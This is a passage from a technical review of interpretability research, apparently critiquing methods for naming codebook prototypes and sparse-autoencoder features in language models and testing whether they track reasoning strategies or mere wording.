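In the later layers, several states often share a prototype, and these states tend to have similar next tokens. Suppose states 17 and 62 both usually lead to states in the thirties. A prototype active on both would look inconsistent to someone reading the inputs, but "a 3 comes next" would describe it well. A prototype for a strategy could look inconsistent in the same way, since a strategy shows in the next steps of a solution. Someone who names the prototype using only the text before the activation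 might miss the strategy.

### Dragons, football and months

Ordinary text has no list of true states to check prototypes against. Tamkin and colleagues read the passages that activated each prototype and found prototypes for months, names starting with "B", units of area, negative emotions and fighting. The match is sometimes indirect. The fighting prototype could be active on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the model stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later.

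Tamkin and colleagues say that most prototypes in one-layer models have a clear meaning but many in larger models don't, though they give no percentages. According to Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, many prototypes in the 24-layer model look uninterpretable at a glance. For some of the clear ones, the researchers wrote search patterns, such as one for years beginning with 2, and used them to check the names. The prototypes were over 30% more precise than the best neurons. But the researchers had chosen prototypes that already looked interpretable, so the result doesn't show how common such prototypes are.

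For the steering experiment, they looked for prototypes that were active on more than half the tokens in some passage, and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They then activated these prototypes on every token while the model wrote. In the milder version, each topic prototype replaced one of the poorest matches among the eight active prototypes. In the stronger version, copies of a topic prototype filled all eight places in each attention head that had one. For the 24-layer model, the share of texts that mentioned the topic rose as follows:

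| Topic | No steering | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

These are large effects, but every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that each condition had only 40 texts. A keyword search decided whether a text mentioned the topic, and the search for video games looked only for "game", which could also appear in a text about football. The milder version also activated 12 to 18 prototypes at once, so its results support the group's name more than the name of any one prototype. The results also leave open what steering can establish about a model's normal behaviour.

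None of these names describes a strategy. "State 40" identifies the machine's current state, and "dragon" identifies what a story is about. Tamkin and colleagues later added an experiment that steered the gender of pronouns, which is also a property of the text. They left steering "logical flow" to future work, though it is probably the closest item on their list to a reasoning strategy. The results show that prototypes can have accurate names when they represent a word, a topic or a state, but whether this also holds for procedures is an open question.

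### Inconsistent prototypes in a game

Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They count Codebook Features among the studies that support interpretability with hand-picked examples. That is fair for the language models in Codebook Features but less fair for the state machine. Their own experiment measured consistency across a whole codebook.

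They studied IRIS, a system that learns to play games by predicting how the game will respond to its actions. It encodes each image of the game as a combination of prototypes from a codebook of 512. The game was Crafter, an open-world survival game similar to Minecraft. If the codebook had divided the game into concepts, one prototype might stand for water and another for stone.

The researchers collected 127,434 steps of play from 714 episodes. For each prototype that IRIS selected for an image, they used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most for that prototype. They cut out those parts and turned each patch into a vector with ResNet50, an image classifier. For each prototype, they measured how similar its patches were to their average. A prototype for water should have patches that resemble each other far more than random patches do.

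Most prototypes did barely better than the random cuttings. Only a handful were clearly consistent, including ones for grass, water and stone, and even these had exceptions. Some of the better ones had several separate clusters of cuttings, which suggests that they had several meanings. The training also didn't guarantee that each meaning belonged to only one prototype. The heatmaps for a given prototype tended to cover the same region of the screen, so position may explain some of the consistency. For example, one of the clearest prototypes focused on the numbers in the player's inventory, which always appear in the same area.

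The measurements also have problems. The researchers discarded the 90% of heatmaps that were zero everywhere. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the 512 prototypes, but they may not represent how the prototypes normally work. ResNet50 was also trained on photographs, so it may be poor at telling apart small pieces of a pixelated game. Some prototypes could be more consistent than they appear.

Eaton and colleagues' explanation matters more for language models than their exact numbers do. IRIS is trained only to rebuild the whole image from a combination of prototypes, and every vector it encodes contains information from the whole image, so training does not favor keeping water in one prototype and stone in another. The state-machine model differed because each codebook could pass on only one prototype at a time. Zheng and colleagues' system is closer to IRIS. It blends 512 prototypes into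 each thinking token, and only the blend has to be useful, so a strategy such as "simplify the logarithms" could be spread over dozens of prototypes that mean nothing individually.

### Naming concepts inside text classifiers

Two related projects have since tried to name prototypes from the hidden states of language models. Both use three classification tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, detecting toxic comments, and sorting news into four categories.

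Yu and colleagues represent each prototype by a word cloud of its most frequent tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B, one cloud from the news task contains "Sheffield", "Ramirez" and "Jeter", which they interpret as baseball players. Other clouds seem to represent football clubs, cancer treatment and economic indicators.

To check that these concepts matter to the classification, they remove a prototype's direction $v$ from the hidden state $h$ that the model uses to choose a category:

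$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

For $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (2, 0)$, this leaves $(0, 1)$. They then measure how much the model's confidence changes. On news, the average change was 0.726 for RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned for the task, 0.195 for Qwen and 0.028 for Llama-2-7B. Plain k-means clustering gave 0.718, 0.203 and 0.010, so learning a codebook made little difference for RoBERTa and Qwen.

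This test is too coarse to support a specific name. If removing a direction named "oil prices" makes the model less confident that an article belongs under business, the name "business" would explain the result equally well. If "oil prices" is the right name, removing the direction should affect articles about oil more than articles about company takeovers.

Yu and colleagues also had three language models rank the word clouds from their method and two clustering methods. Their method had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task. But the judges also received the text, the correct category and the model's prediction. A judge given the prediction "business" can rank any cloud with business words higher, so the ranking measures how plausible an explanation looks once the prediction is known.

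Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, fit a codebook between two layers so that the prototypes chosen at the lower layer help predict the hidden states at the higher one. Their human test comes closer to checking whether a prototype's name describes what it does. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, but not the reviews or the model's predictions, and guessed whether the model had called each review positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from a clustering method.

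The annotators mostly agreed with each other, so the 266 guesses for each method are closer to 15 correct answers out of 19 for the codebook and 10 out of 19 for clustering. Random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 1% of the time, so the codebook's word clouds do carry information about the model's prediction. The codebook's lead over clustering is less certain. Even if its clouds worked on five reviews where clustering's failed, and never the reverse, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06. People can also guess "negative" from a cloud of negative words without knowing what else the prototype represents. For a strategy prototype, the equivalent test would be to show people two solutions to the same problem and ask them which one activates it.

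Garg and colleagues' removal test has better controls. They compare the effect of removing each prototype's direction with the effect of removing a random direction or the direction of another active prototype. Removing the chosen prototype's direction did more damage than removing the other active prototype's direction in 8 of 9 comparisons. They measure the damage with a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the category from the hidden state, so the test doesn't show directly what the language model itself would do.

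The largest effect was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where removing the direction lowered the probe's accuracy from about 87% to 5.9%. Guessing between positive and negative should give about 50%, but reversing every answer here would give 94%, so the removal flipped the sentiment instead of erasing it. This is possibly because positive and negative reviews lose different directions, which leaves new differences between them that lead the probe to the wrong label. The direction clearly affects the probe's output, but "removing the concept" is a misleading description.

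Another result from Yu and colleagues suggests that prototypes can capture more than individual words. In a negative review, the word "entertainment" activated a prototype whose tokens came from negative reviews 91% of the time. In a positive review, it activated a different prototype, with 97% of its tokens from positive reviews. Word clouds could hide this distinction, since "entertainment" might appear in the clouds for both prototypes. But a prototype that follows a review's sentiment is class-consistent, which is weaker than following a procedure. Yu and colleagues leave the study of reasoning to future work.

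### Names that also fit an untrained model

A name can predict activations accurately even when the model has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed with a random copy of GPT-2. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions used the weights from before training. Others used random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and some of these kept the trained vector for each token. The control was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, so that a word had no consistent representation.

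A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions for 100 features sampled from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. A high average score therefore can't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

This is probably because a random network still treats the same word similarly each time. A feature for the word "therefore" can persist through many layers with random weights. The description "the word 'therefore'" is true and will predict the feature's activations very well, but it describes only the input text.

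Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ in how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. They measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that is active on a single token and 3 bits for one that is equally active on eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random models, as one would expect of features for single words. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept, though, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

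The result is weaker for small models, where the gap between trained and random versions was wider. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Their own experiments tested SAEs, so a codebook might behave differently.

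For prototypes, the remedy is to fit a second codebook to a randomised copy of the model and name its entries by the same procedure. A random network can't solve a logarithm problem, so its prototypes can't represent reasoning strategies. If they still receive names like "logarithms" that score as well as those from the trained model, the scores give no evidence about reasoning. Names that describe real strategies should score higher on the trained model, especially when the test compares different solutions to the same problem.

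### One direction with two meanings

A name can also depend on which texts the namer read. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reported that a single direction in the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, could appear to mean different things on different datasets.

For example, suppose that sentences about songs have hidden states near $(3, 0)$ and sentences containing dates have hidden states near $(0, 3)$. Both have a dot product of about 3 with the direction $(1, 1)$. A namer would call this direction "songs" after reading a dataset with many songs and no dates, and "dates" after reading one with many dates and no songs. Each name would pass a test on held-out sentences from its own dataset, so that test wouldn't expose the mistake.

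A prototype can have the same problem, because it groups all the hidden states nearest to it, even if they come from two unrelated kinds of text. For example, "working backwards" could accurately describe a prototype in grade-school word problems, even though the same prototype is also active on return statements in programming tasks.

Applying the name to a second dataset, as in the test for task-specific prototypes, would catch this failure. Having the namer read examples from several datasets would be even better. The researcher should report a separate score for each dataset, because an average could hide the failure if most of the test passages came from word problems.

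## Could a prototype be tracking wording instead of reasoning?

Testing a prototype's name on several datasets doesn't help if the same stock phrases appear in all of them. Models that reason in text often write "wait", "let me check" or "first, I need to", whatever the subject. A prototype for such phrases would be active in algebra, programming and everyday questions, and a namer could easily call it "reflection" or "planning". Research on this problem has used SAEs on open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Several groups have linked SAE features to reasoning, and one has tried to show that such features mostly track wording.

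### Choosing features by their words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, noticed that reasoning models use vocabulary associated with human thinking. They hypothesised that these words mark specific moments of reasoning inside the model, and looked for SAE features that activate selectively on them. Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, also started from a list of reasoning words, but chose features that make the model more likely to write those words. A third approach compares reasoning text with other text and keeps the features whose activations differ most.

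The first two rules tie a feature to certain words before anyone tests what it represents. If a feature raises the probability of "wait", steering the model with it should produce more "wait", and the model already often checks its work after writing that word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a feature for the word alone would therefore also produce more checking.

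The third rule has a similar weakness, since reasoning text differs from other text in many ways. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason. The reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and they expressed uncertainty, backtracked and tried out examples more often. A feature that tracked hesitant phrasing would therefore separate reasoning text from other text very well.

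### A small set of reasoning categories

The strongest positive evidence comes from a later paper by the same group, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on reasoning traces from nine models, averaging the hidden states in each sentence. Their final SAEs had only 5 to 15 features, which makes them more like a small codebook than the usual dictionary with thousands of entries. For each feature, a language model read 100 of the sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random ones, then named the category.

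The categories are also unusually stable. When Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-feature SAE from five different seeds, 93% of the features matched between runs at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% matched in large SAEs.

To test whether the categories matter, Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid of a reasoning model and the base model it came from:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
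2. If they disagree, the SAE finds the category that is most active in the reasoning model's hidden state.
3. The hybrid adds a vector for that category to the base model's hidden state, and the base model chooses the token.

The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes. On grade-school problems, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, its reasoning version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the average over three mathematics tests was 76%. For models trained on another model's solutions, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%. Their results average 11% only if they include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Without it, the average is about 8%.

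They also ran controls on two of the reinforcement-learning models:

| Version of the hybrid | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Full system | about 77% for both models |
| Random category at each step | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions in place of the category vectors | −28% and −13% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |

The second row shows that the choice of category matters, which removing a whole codebook can't show. But categories of wording could pass this control too. Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models' predictions differed. A vector could encode "verify the last result" or just "start with 'Wait'", and using the wrong vector would hurt performance in either case. The reasoning model also determines where to intervene and which category to use, so the base model doesn't select its own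 strategy.

The categories are meant to capture operations such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. Someone adding the numbers from 1 to 100 might check a result whether they add term by term or in pairs, so even a category that truly represented checking would not distinguish these strategies.

### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues suspected that many reasoning features detect phrases. They call a feature genuine only if it meets three criteria:

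1. Reasoning specificity: the feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. Non-spurious correlation: it stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. Semantic invariance: it responds similarly when someone rewords a passage without changing the reasoning.

For the first criterion, they took reasoning text from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions and one of general questions with written reasoning. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut each to at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words. A feature's score on an excerpt was its highest activation on any token.

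They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}.$$

If a feature averages 5 on reasoning excerpts and 3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both, then $d = 0.8$. By convention this is a large effect, but the two sets of scores still overlap. If both followed bell curves, a random reasoning excerpt would score higher than a random excerpt of other text only 71% of the time.

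Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking rule, across six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They kept the 100 highest-ranked features in each. In the 14 main configurations, the average $d$ of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the SAEs contain features that separate reasoning text from other text.

### Adding a few words to ordinary text

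For the second criterion, the researchers found the tokens on which each candidate feature was most active in reasoning text. They inserted three of these tokens into each of 500 ordinary excerpts, either at the beginning, spread through the text, or in place of random words. In other versions of the test, they inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They compared the feature's activations on the altered excerpts with those on 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by its largest effect among eight versions.

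| Class | Condition | Share of candidates in the main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ or $p \ge 0.05$ | 26% |

The share of candidates sensitive to the inserted tokens ranged from 45% to 90% across the 14 main configurations, and from 43% to 96% across all 22. These figures count all of the first three classes as sensitive.

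A feature can count as "sensitive" even if the inserted words raise its average by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation. Such effects are probably real, because chance would produce one that large in any of the eight versions less than 1% of the time. But a feature could track reasoning and also respond slightly to words that usually accompany it. The 44% with large effects are stronger evidence that features track wording, though this share varies by model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at most 8% of candidates were token-driven.

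The size of the response also depends on whether one compares means or medians. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues report mean activations of 417 for ordinary excerpts, 550 for excerpts with a few inserted words, and 558 for reasoning text, so the insertions seem to bring ordinary text almost level with reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertions closed only 36% of the gap. This difference suggests that a minority of very strong responses accounts for much of the change in the mean.

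Inserting "therefore" may prepare a model to write a conclusion, even in a text about gardening. A feature for "a conclusion comes next" would respond to the inserted word but could still play a part in real reasoning. Ma and colleagues' second criterion excludes that feature by definition. Inserting three unrelated words as a further control would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the text.

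### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features that passed the injection test went on to a harder one, with up to 20 per configuration. Gemini 3 Pro read a feature's strongest tokens and excerpts and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text to prove that the feature doesn't track reasoning:

- A false positive is text without reasoning that activates the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
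- A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating excerpt that brings the feature below 5% of that maximum.

For a feature with a maximum of 40, the thresholds are 20 and 2. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds. It then classified the feature using all the results.

None of the 248 features from the main configurations were judged genuine, and 236 of them were rejected with high confidence. All 117 features tested in three further models were also rejected.

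One of these features was active on an explanation that one can multiply 63 by 400 in two steps, first by 4 and then by 100. Gemini proposed that the feature detects words for handling parts separately. The feature was strongly active on a passage about packing china, in which the narrator wraps plates separately and cushions cups individually. It was inactive on a paraphrase saying that patterns like powers of ten make large multiplications simpler.

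Neither counterexample is completely convincing. Packing china in a sensible order is a simple plan, and *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts planning as one of five kinds of reasoning. The paraphrase mentions shortcuts in general but omits both 63 and 400, so it no longer works through the calculation. A feature that tracked breaking a calculation into steps should therefore be inactive there.

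Other examples are better evidence that a feature can track wording. One feature was active on a passage in which a narrator works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of 7. It was inactive on a paraphrase in which Jane starts with 7 and gives away 4, and subtracting gives the number left. The paraphrase keeps the reasoning but drops the first-person planning. The same feature was active on a passage about stocking a break room and organising tangled cables, which contains little reasoning.

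The procedure is also very strict, because ten rounds allow Gemini 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. If a feature responded correctly to 90% of these deliberately difficult texts, independently each time, Gemini would still find at least three failures of each kind about 79% of the time. But the actual features failed much faster. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two. A feature with 90% accuracy would fail that quickly only about 0.5% of the time, so most of the features were far less reliable than this on the texts Gemini wrote.

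Gemini's texts may still not have been a fair test, because the same model proposed the explanation, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict. The experiments also included no feature already known to represent reasoning, so they can't show how often the procedure would accept one.

### Steering can damage the model

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma-3-12B by adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. They then measured accuracy on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

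| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal. That fits feature 578 but not feature 1053, which cut the GPQA score by almost two-thirds, to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

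Adding any direction at such a strength could disrupt the model, so this result doesn't show that feature 1053 is important for reasoning. The feature could still be important, because more of a useful feature isn't necessarily better. Ma and colleagues treat steering as an unreliable sign of reasoning.

Suppressing features can have a similarly ambiguous effect. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing the most active sparse features in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model consistently disrupted its mathematical typesetting and the box around its final answer. When the model was reasoning at length, suppression also made its text longer and less informative, with more comments about its own thinking.

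### Why sparsity might favour wording

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might prefer phrases. They imagine that a hidden state during reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction $v_1$. The second part varies from one passage to the next and is spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions, with strengths drawn from a bell curve. The SAE has one feature for every direction, so it could reconstruct everything if there were no penalty for using features.

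With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total strength, the best solution reduces each strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets any strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero. If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue falls from 1 to 0.75. The varied part has the same overall size as the cue but consists of many small pieces, and every piece smaller than 0.25 is set to zero.

The theorem limits how much of the varied part survives, measured as squared strength:

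$$\text{recovered share} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

| Directions, $k - 1$ | Typical size of each piece | $u$ | Upper bound | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The last column comes from an exact formula in the proof. By the same measure, the cue keeps 56% no matter how many other directions there are. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features. As the number of directions grows, the share of the varied part that those features can recover falls toward zero.

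The calculation is correct, but its relevance to reasoning depends on what the two parts stand for. Ma and colleagues describe the varied part as differences in phrasing, division into steps and rhetorical structure between equivalent passages. Much of that is wording, which a good reasoning feature should ignore. The part that survives is whatever the passages have in common. This could be the word "wait" or, if the model represents it in a consistent direction, the reasoning itself, and the theorem applies equally to both.

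The theorem also assumes that the variation has no structure. Suppose every pairing solution added one fixed vector to the hidden state and every term-by-term solution added another. Each vector would be a stable direction, like the cue, and an SAE could learn a feature for it. Researchers want to find out whether strategies look like this inside a model. The theorem shows how an SAE could lose reasoning that is spread thinly over many directions, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

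### What the test leaves open

Ma and colleagues examined features one at a time, so if a strategy were spread over ten features, each one would fail their test. They acknowledge that several features together might represent reasoning, or that one feature might combine a cue with some real reasoning.

Their excerpts are also only 50 words long, which leaves room for a plan or a step or two of a solution, but rarely for a whole strategy. A feature that activates only in the second half of an inductive proof might never enter the top 100. The ranking also compares mathematics and explanatory answers with general text, so it can favour features that respond to subject matter or formal style.

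Ma and colleagues also didn't directly test the features that other groups selected. They used Galichin's SAE for one model but chose features from it with their own ranking. They didn't test Venhoff's small sentence-level SAEs.

Most importantly, they studied reasoning in general. Most solutions don't use pairing, so a feature for pairing should be inactive on most reasoning and would score badly on the first criterion. Their results are good evidence against labelling a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but much weaker evidence about whether a feature could distinguish two strategies for the same problem.

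### Would longer passages help?

One reply is that a single token is the wrong unit for finding reasoning. Suppose the word "wait" adds 8 to the hidden state in one direction on one token of a 64-token passage, while backtracking adds 0.5 in another direction on every token. The word is 16 times as strong on that token, but averaged over the passage, it contributes 0.125 and backtracking contributes 0.5.

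Venhoff and colleagues' sentence averages use this idea. *Step-level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs whole reasoning steps from a sparse code and the earlier context. Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether longer units help with the problem of wording, using chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average hidden state of a chunk, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both. Wang and colleagues compared all three with two token-level SAEs of the same size, BatchTopK and Temporal.

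The researchers studied five kinds of reasoning: explaining causes, planning, backtracking, following an assumption, and induction (extending a pattern from examples). A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind. The researchers used 400 passages per kind to choose one feature from each SAE. They set each feature's cut-off so that it was active on at most 5% of unrelated documents, then tested it on the remaining 100 passages and two rewritten versions of each. One version kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, while the other kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

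The Mean-Chunk feature was active 66% of the time on backtracking passages without cue words, while the features from both token-level SAEs were active less than 5% of the time. This is the best evidence here that a single feature can detect a kind of reasoning even when the wording changes.

The comparison is harder on the token-level SAEs, though, because the rewritten passages without reasoning had to include words that strongly activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and the passages without cues had to avoid such words. No passages targeted the chunk-level features' weaknesses in the same way. A fairer test would give every SAE counterexamples based on its own strongest cues, as Ma and colleagues did.

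Wang and colleagues' overall score averages the rate at which a feature detects reasoning without cues and the rate at which it ignores cues without reasoning. A feature that is always active or never active would score 50%, so that is the baseline. On these passages, BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, both below the baseline. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%, which is above the baseline but far from reliable.

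Part of the difference comes from scoring. The researchers counted a token-level feature as active if it exceeded its cut-off on any token in the document. When they instead averaged the feature's activations over 128-token chunks, misleading cues in the backtracking test triggered BatchTopK 24 percentage points less often, but its detection rate for the original passages fell by 31 points.

Even the 66% might reflect content that often accompanies backtracking. Stories about backtracking usually contain an obstacle, such as a blocked road or a failed experiment. The obstacle is still there after "wait" is removed, but it probably disappears when the reasoning is removed. A feature for obstacles could therefore do well on both versions. Distinguishing it from a feature for backtracking would require passages in which an obstacle appears but nobody changes their plan.

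Using longer units of text can also replace one confounder, wording, with another, subject matter. Cross-Chunk predicts a neighbouring passage, and neighbouring passages usually share a subject. It was the best of the SAEs at finding passages from the same document and at sorting scientific papers by field. These abilities are useful, but they involve grouping texts by class, and an SAE that follows subject instead of wording is no closer to finding a reasoning strategy.

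### What carries over to codebooks

The tests themselves carry over easily. For the pairing prototype, the three criteria become a comparison between two strategies:

| Solution to 1 + 2 + … + 100 | A prototype for pairing should be | A prototype for the words should be |
|---|---|---|
| Term by term, with a remark added about "pairs" and "101" | Inactive | Active |
| Pairing, reworded as matching small numbers with large ones to make "one more than a hundred" each time | Active | Inactive |

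Under hard selection, the natural measure is how often rewording changes which prototype is selected. The same test could be applied to CIRF's addition label. If the label stayed the same when "4 + 6 = 10" was reworded as "the red and green peaches come to ten altogether", it would be harder to argue that the label depends only on the plus sign.

If the formula Zheng and colleagues published is complete, their prototypes' weights stay the same whether one inserts words into a problem or replaces the problem entirely. The prototypes could therefore appear immune to wording without tracking reasoning. Inserting words is a useful test only for prototypes that already distinguish between strategies.

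The theorem doesn't apply directly, since a codebook usually has no penalty on strength, but hard selection has its own limit. By a standard result in information theory, a codebook with $M$ entries can preserve at most a fraction $1 - M^{-2/n}$ of variation that follows a bell curve and is spread evenly over $n$ directions. With 512 entries, the maximum is 54% for 16 directions, 18% for 64 and 8% for 144. Choosing a single entry therefore also loses most of any reasoning that is spread thinly over many directions. Soft mixing avoids this limit because its weights can vary continuously. Like the theorem, the limit has little bearing on strategies that recur in a few stable directions.

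It is still unclear whether prototypes follow wording as often as SAE features do, because Ma and colleagues tested only SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features. A codebook of 512 prototypes is too small to give every common phrase its own, so each prototype may have to cover a broader group of hidden states. But if hidden states differ mostly in layout and vocabulary, these broader groups could still be based on wording. Goudarzi and colleagues' clusters are somewhat encouraging because, in most of their models, most paraphrases of a problem stayed in the original cluster. However, they reworded the questions, and testing a strategy prototype requires rewording the solutions.

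## Does the model use the prototype it appears to select?

Suppose prototype 37 is active on all pairing solutions and on nothing else. The model may still compute its next step from other parts of the hidden state, so a researcher has to change the prototype and see what happens to the output.

### Information that later layers ignore

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the second is 1 for pairing and −1 for term by term. The next layer outputs three times the first number plus zero times the second. A probe, or small classifier, trained on such states could identify the strategy from the second number every time, but changing that number from 1 to −1 would not change the output.

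A probe can even succeed when the hidden state doesn't represent the property at all, because the probe can learn the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The language model can't have represented these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real task, and call the difference selectivity.

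A control task for strategies could give each problem a random label, A or B, then train the probe on some solutions to each problem and test it on others. If the probe scores 95% on strategies and 90% on the random labels, it can memorise problems, so the 95% is only weak evidence that the hidden states contain the strategy. If it instead scores 52% on the random labels, the hidden states probably do contain the strategy in an easily readable form, but even this would not show that the model uses it.

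*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model uses the properties that probes can read from its hidden states. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until new linear probes could no longer find the property. They then let the model continue from the altered states and compared the damage to its predictions with the damage from removing equally many random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much removing it mattered. Codebooks fitted to a finished model, like that of Yu and colleagues, may have the same problem, because choosing the nearest prototype reads the hidden state much as a probe does.

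### Removing or replacing a prototype

The simplest intervention is to remove one prototype, but "remove" can mean several things. In the earlier example with the hidden state (2, 1), hard selection passes on the prototype (2, 0). A researcher who wants to take it away has at least three options:

| Method of removal | Vector that later layers receive |
|---|---|
| Put zeros in its place | (0, 0) |
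| Block it, so that the next nearest prototype is selected | (1, 2) |
| Use the average of the three prototypes | (0.67, 1) |

These may have quite different effects, so a paper needs to state which one it used. With any of them, a drop in accuracy only shows that the output depended on the vector in some way. The prototype's name could still be wrong, just as removing Zheng and colleagues' whole codebook couldn't show what any entry meant.

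The damage from removing a prototype is more informative when compared with the damage from removing a random one. The random prototype should have about the same length, because longer vectors usually have larger effects. It should also be active about as often. If prototype 37 is active on 40% of tokens and the random one on 0.1%, removing prototype 37 everywhere would do more damage even if it only tracked line breaks. The same matching makes sense when a researcher replaces the original with a random prototype.

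Cho and colleagues tested the easiest case, SAE features that respond to a single word. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the hidden state and measured the change in the model's score for that word. As controls, they used random features from the same SAE with average activations within a factor of two of the tested feature's. This test gave significant results in 178 of 208 layers.

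A significant effect can still be small. For ordinary nouns, the score fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the word's odds by about 6% if the other words' scores stay the same. For digits, it fell by 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. Cho and colleagues had also selected features whose vectors resemble the word's own vector, so an effect on that word was already likely. They compared these features with others that resemble the word's vector to a similar degree, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine configurations. These features therefore do contribute to the output, but the result concerns the score of one word, and a reasoning strategy would have to affect a whole series of steps.

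### A transplant test for pairing

The strongest test moves a prototype from one problem to another and checks for a specific change. Suppose a model usually adds 1 + 2 + … + 100 term by term, and selects prototype 12 just before it starts. On 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 + 23 + 27 it forms pairs and selects prototype 37. The experiment then goes as follows:

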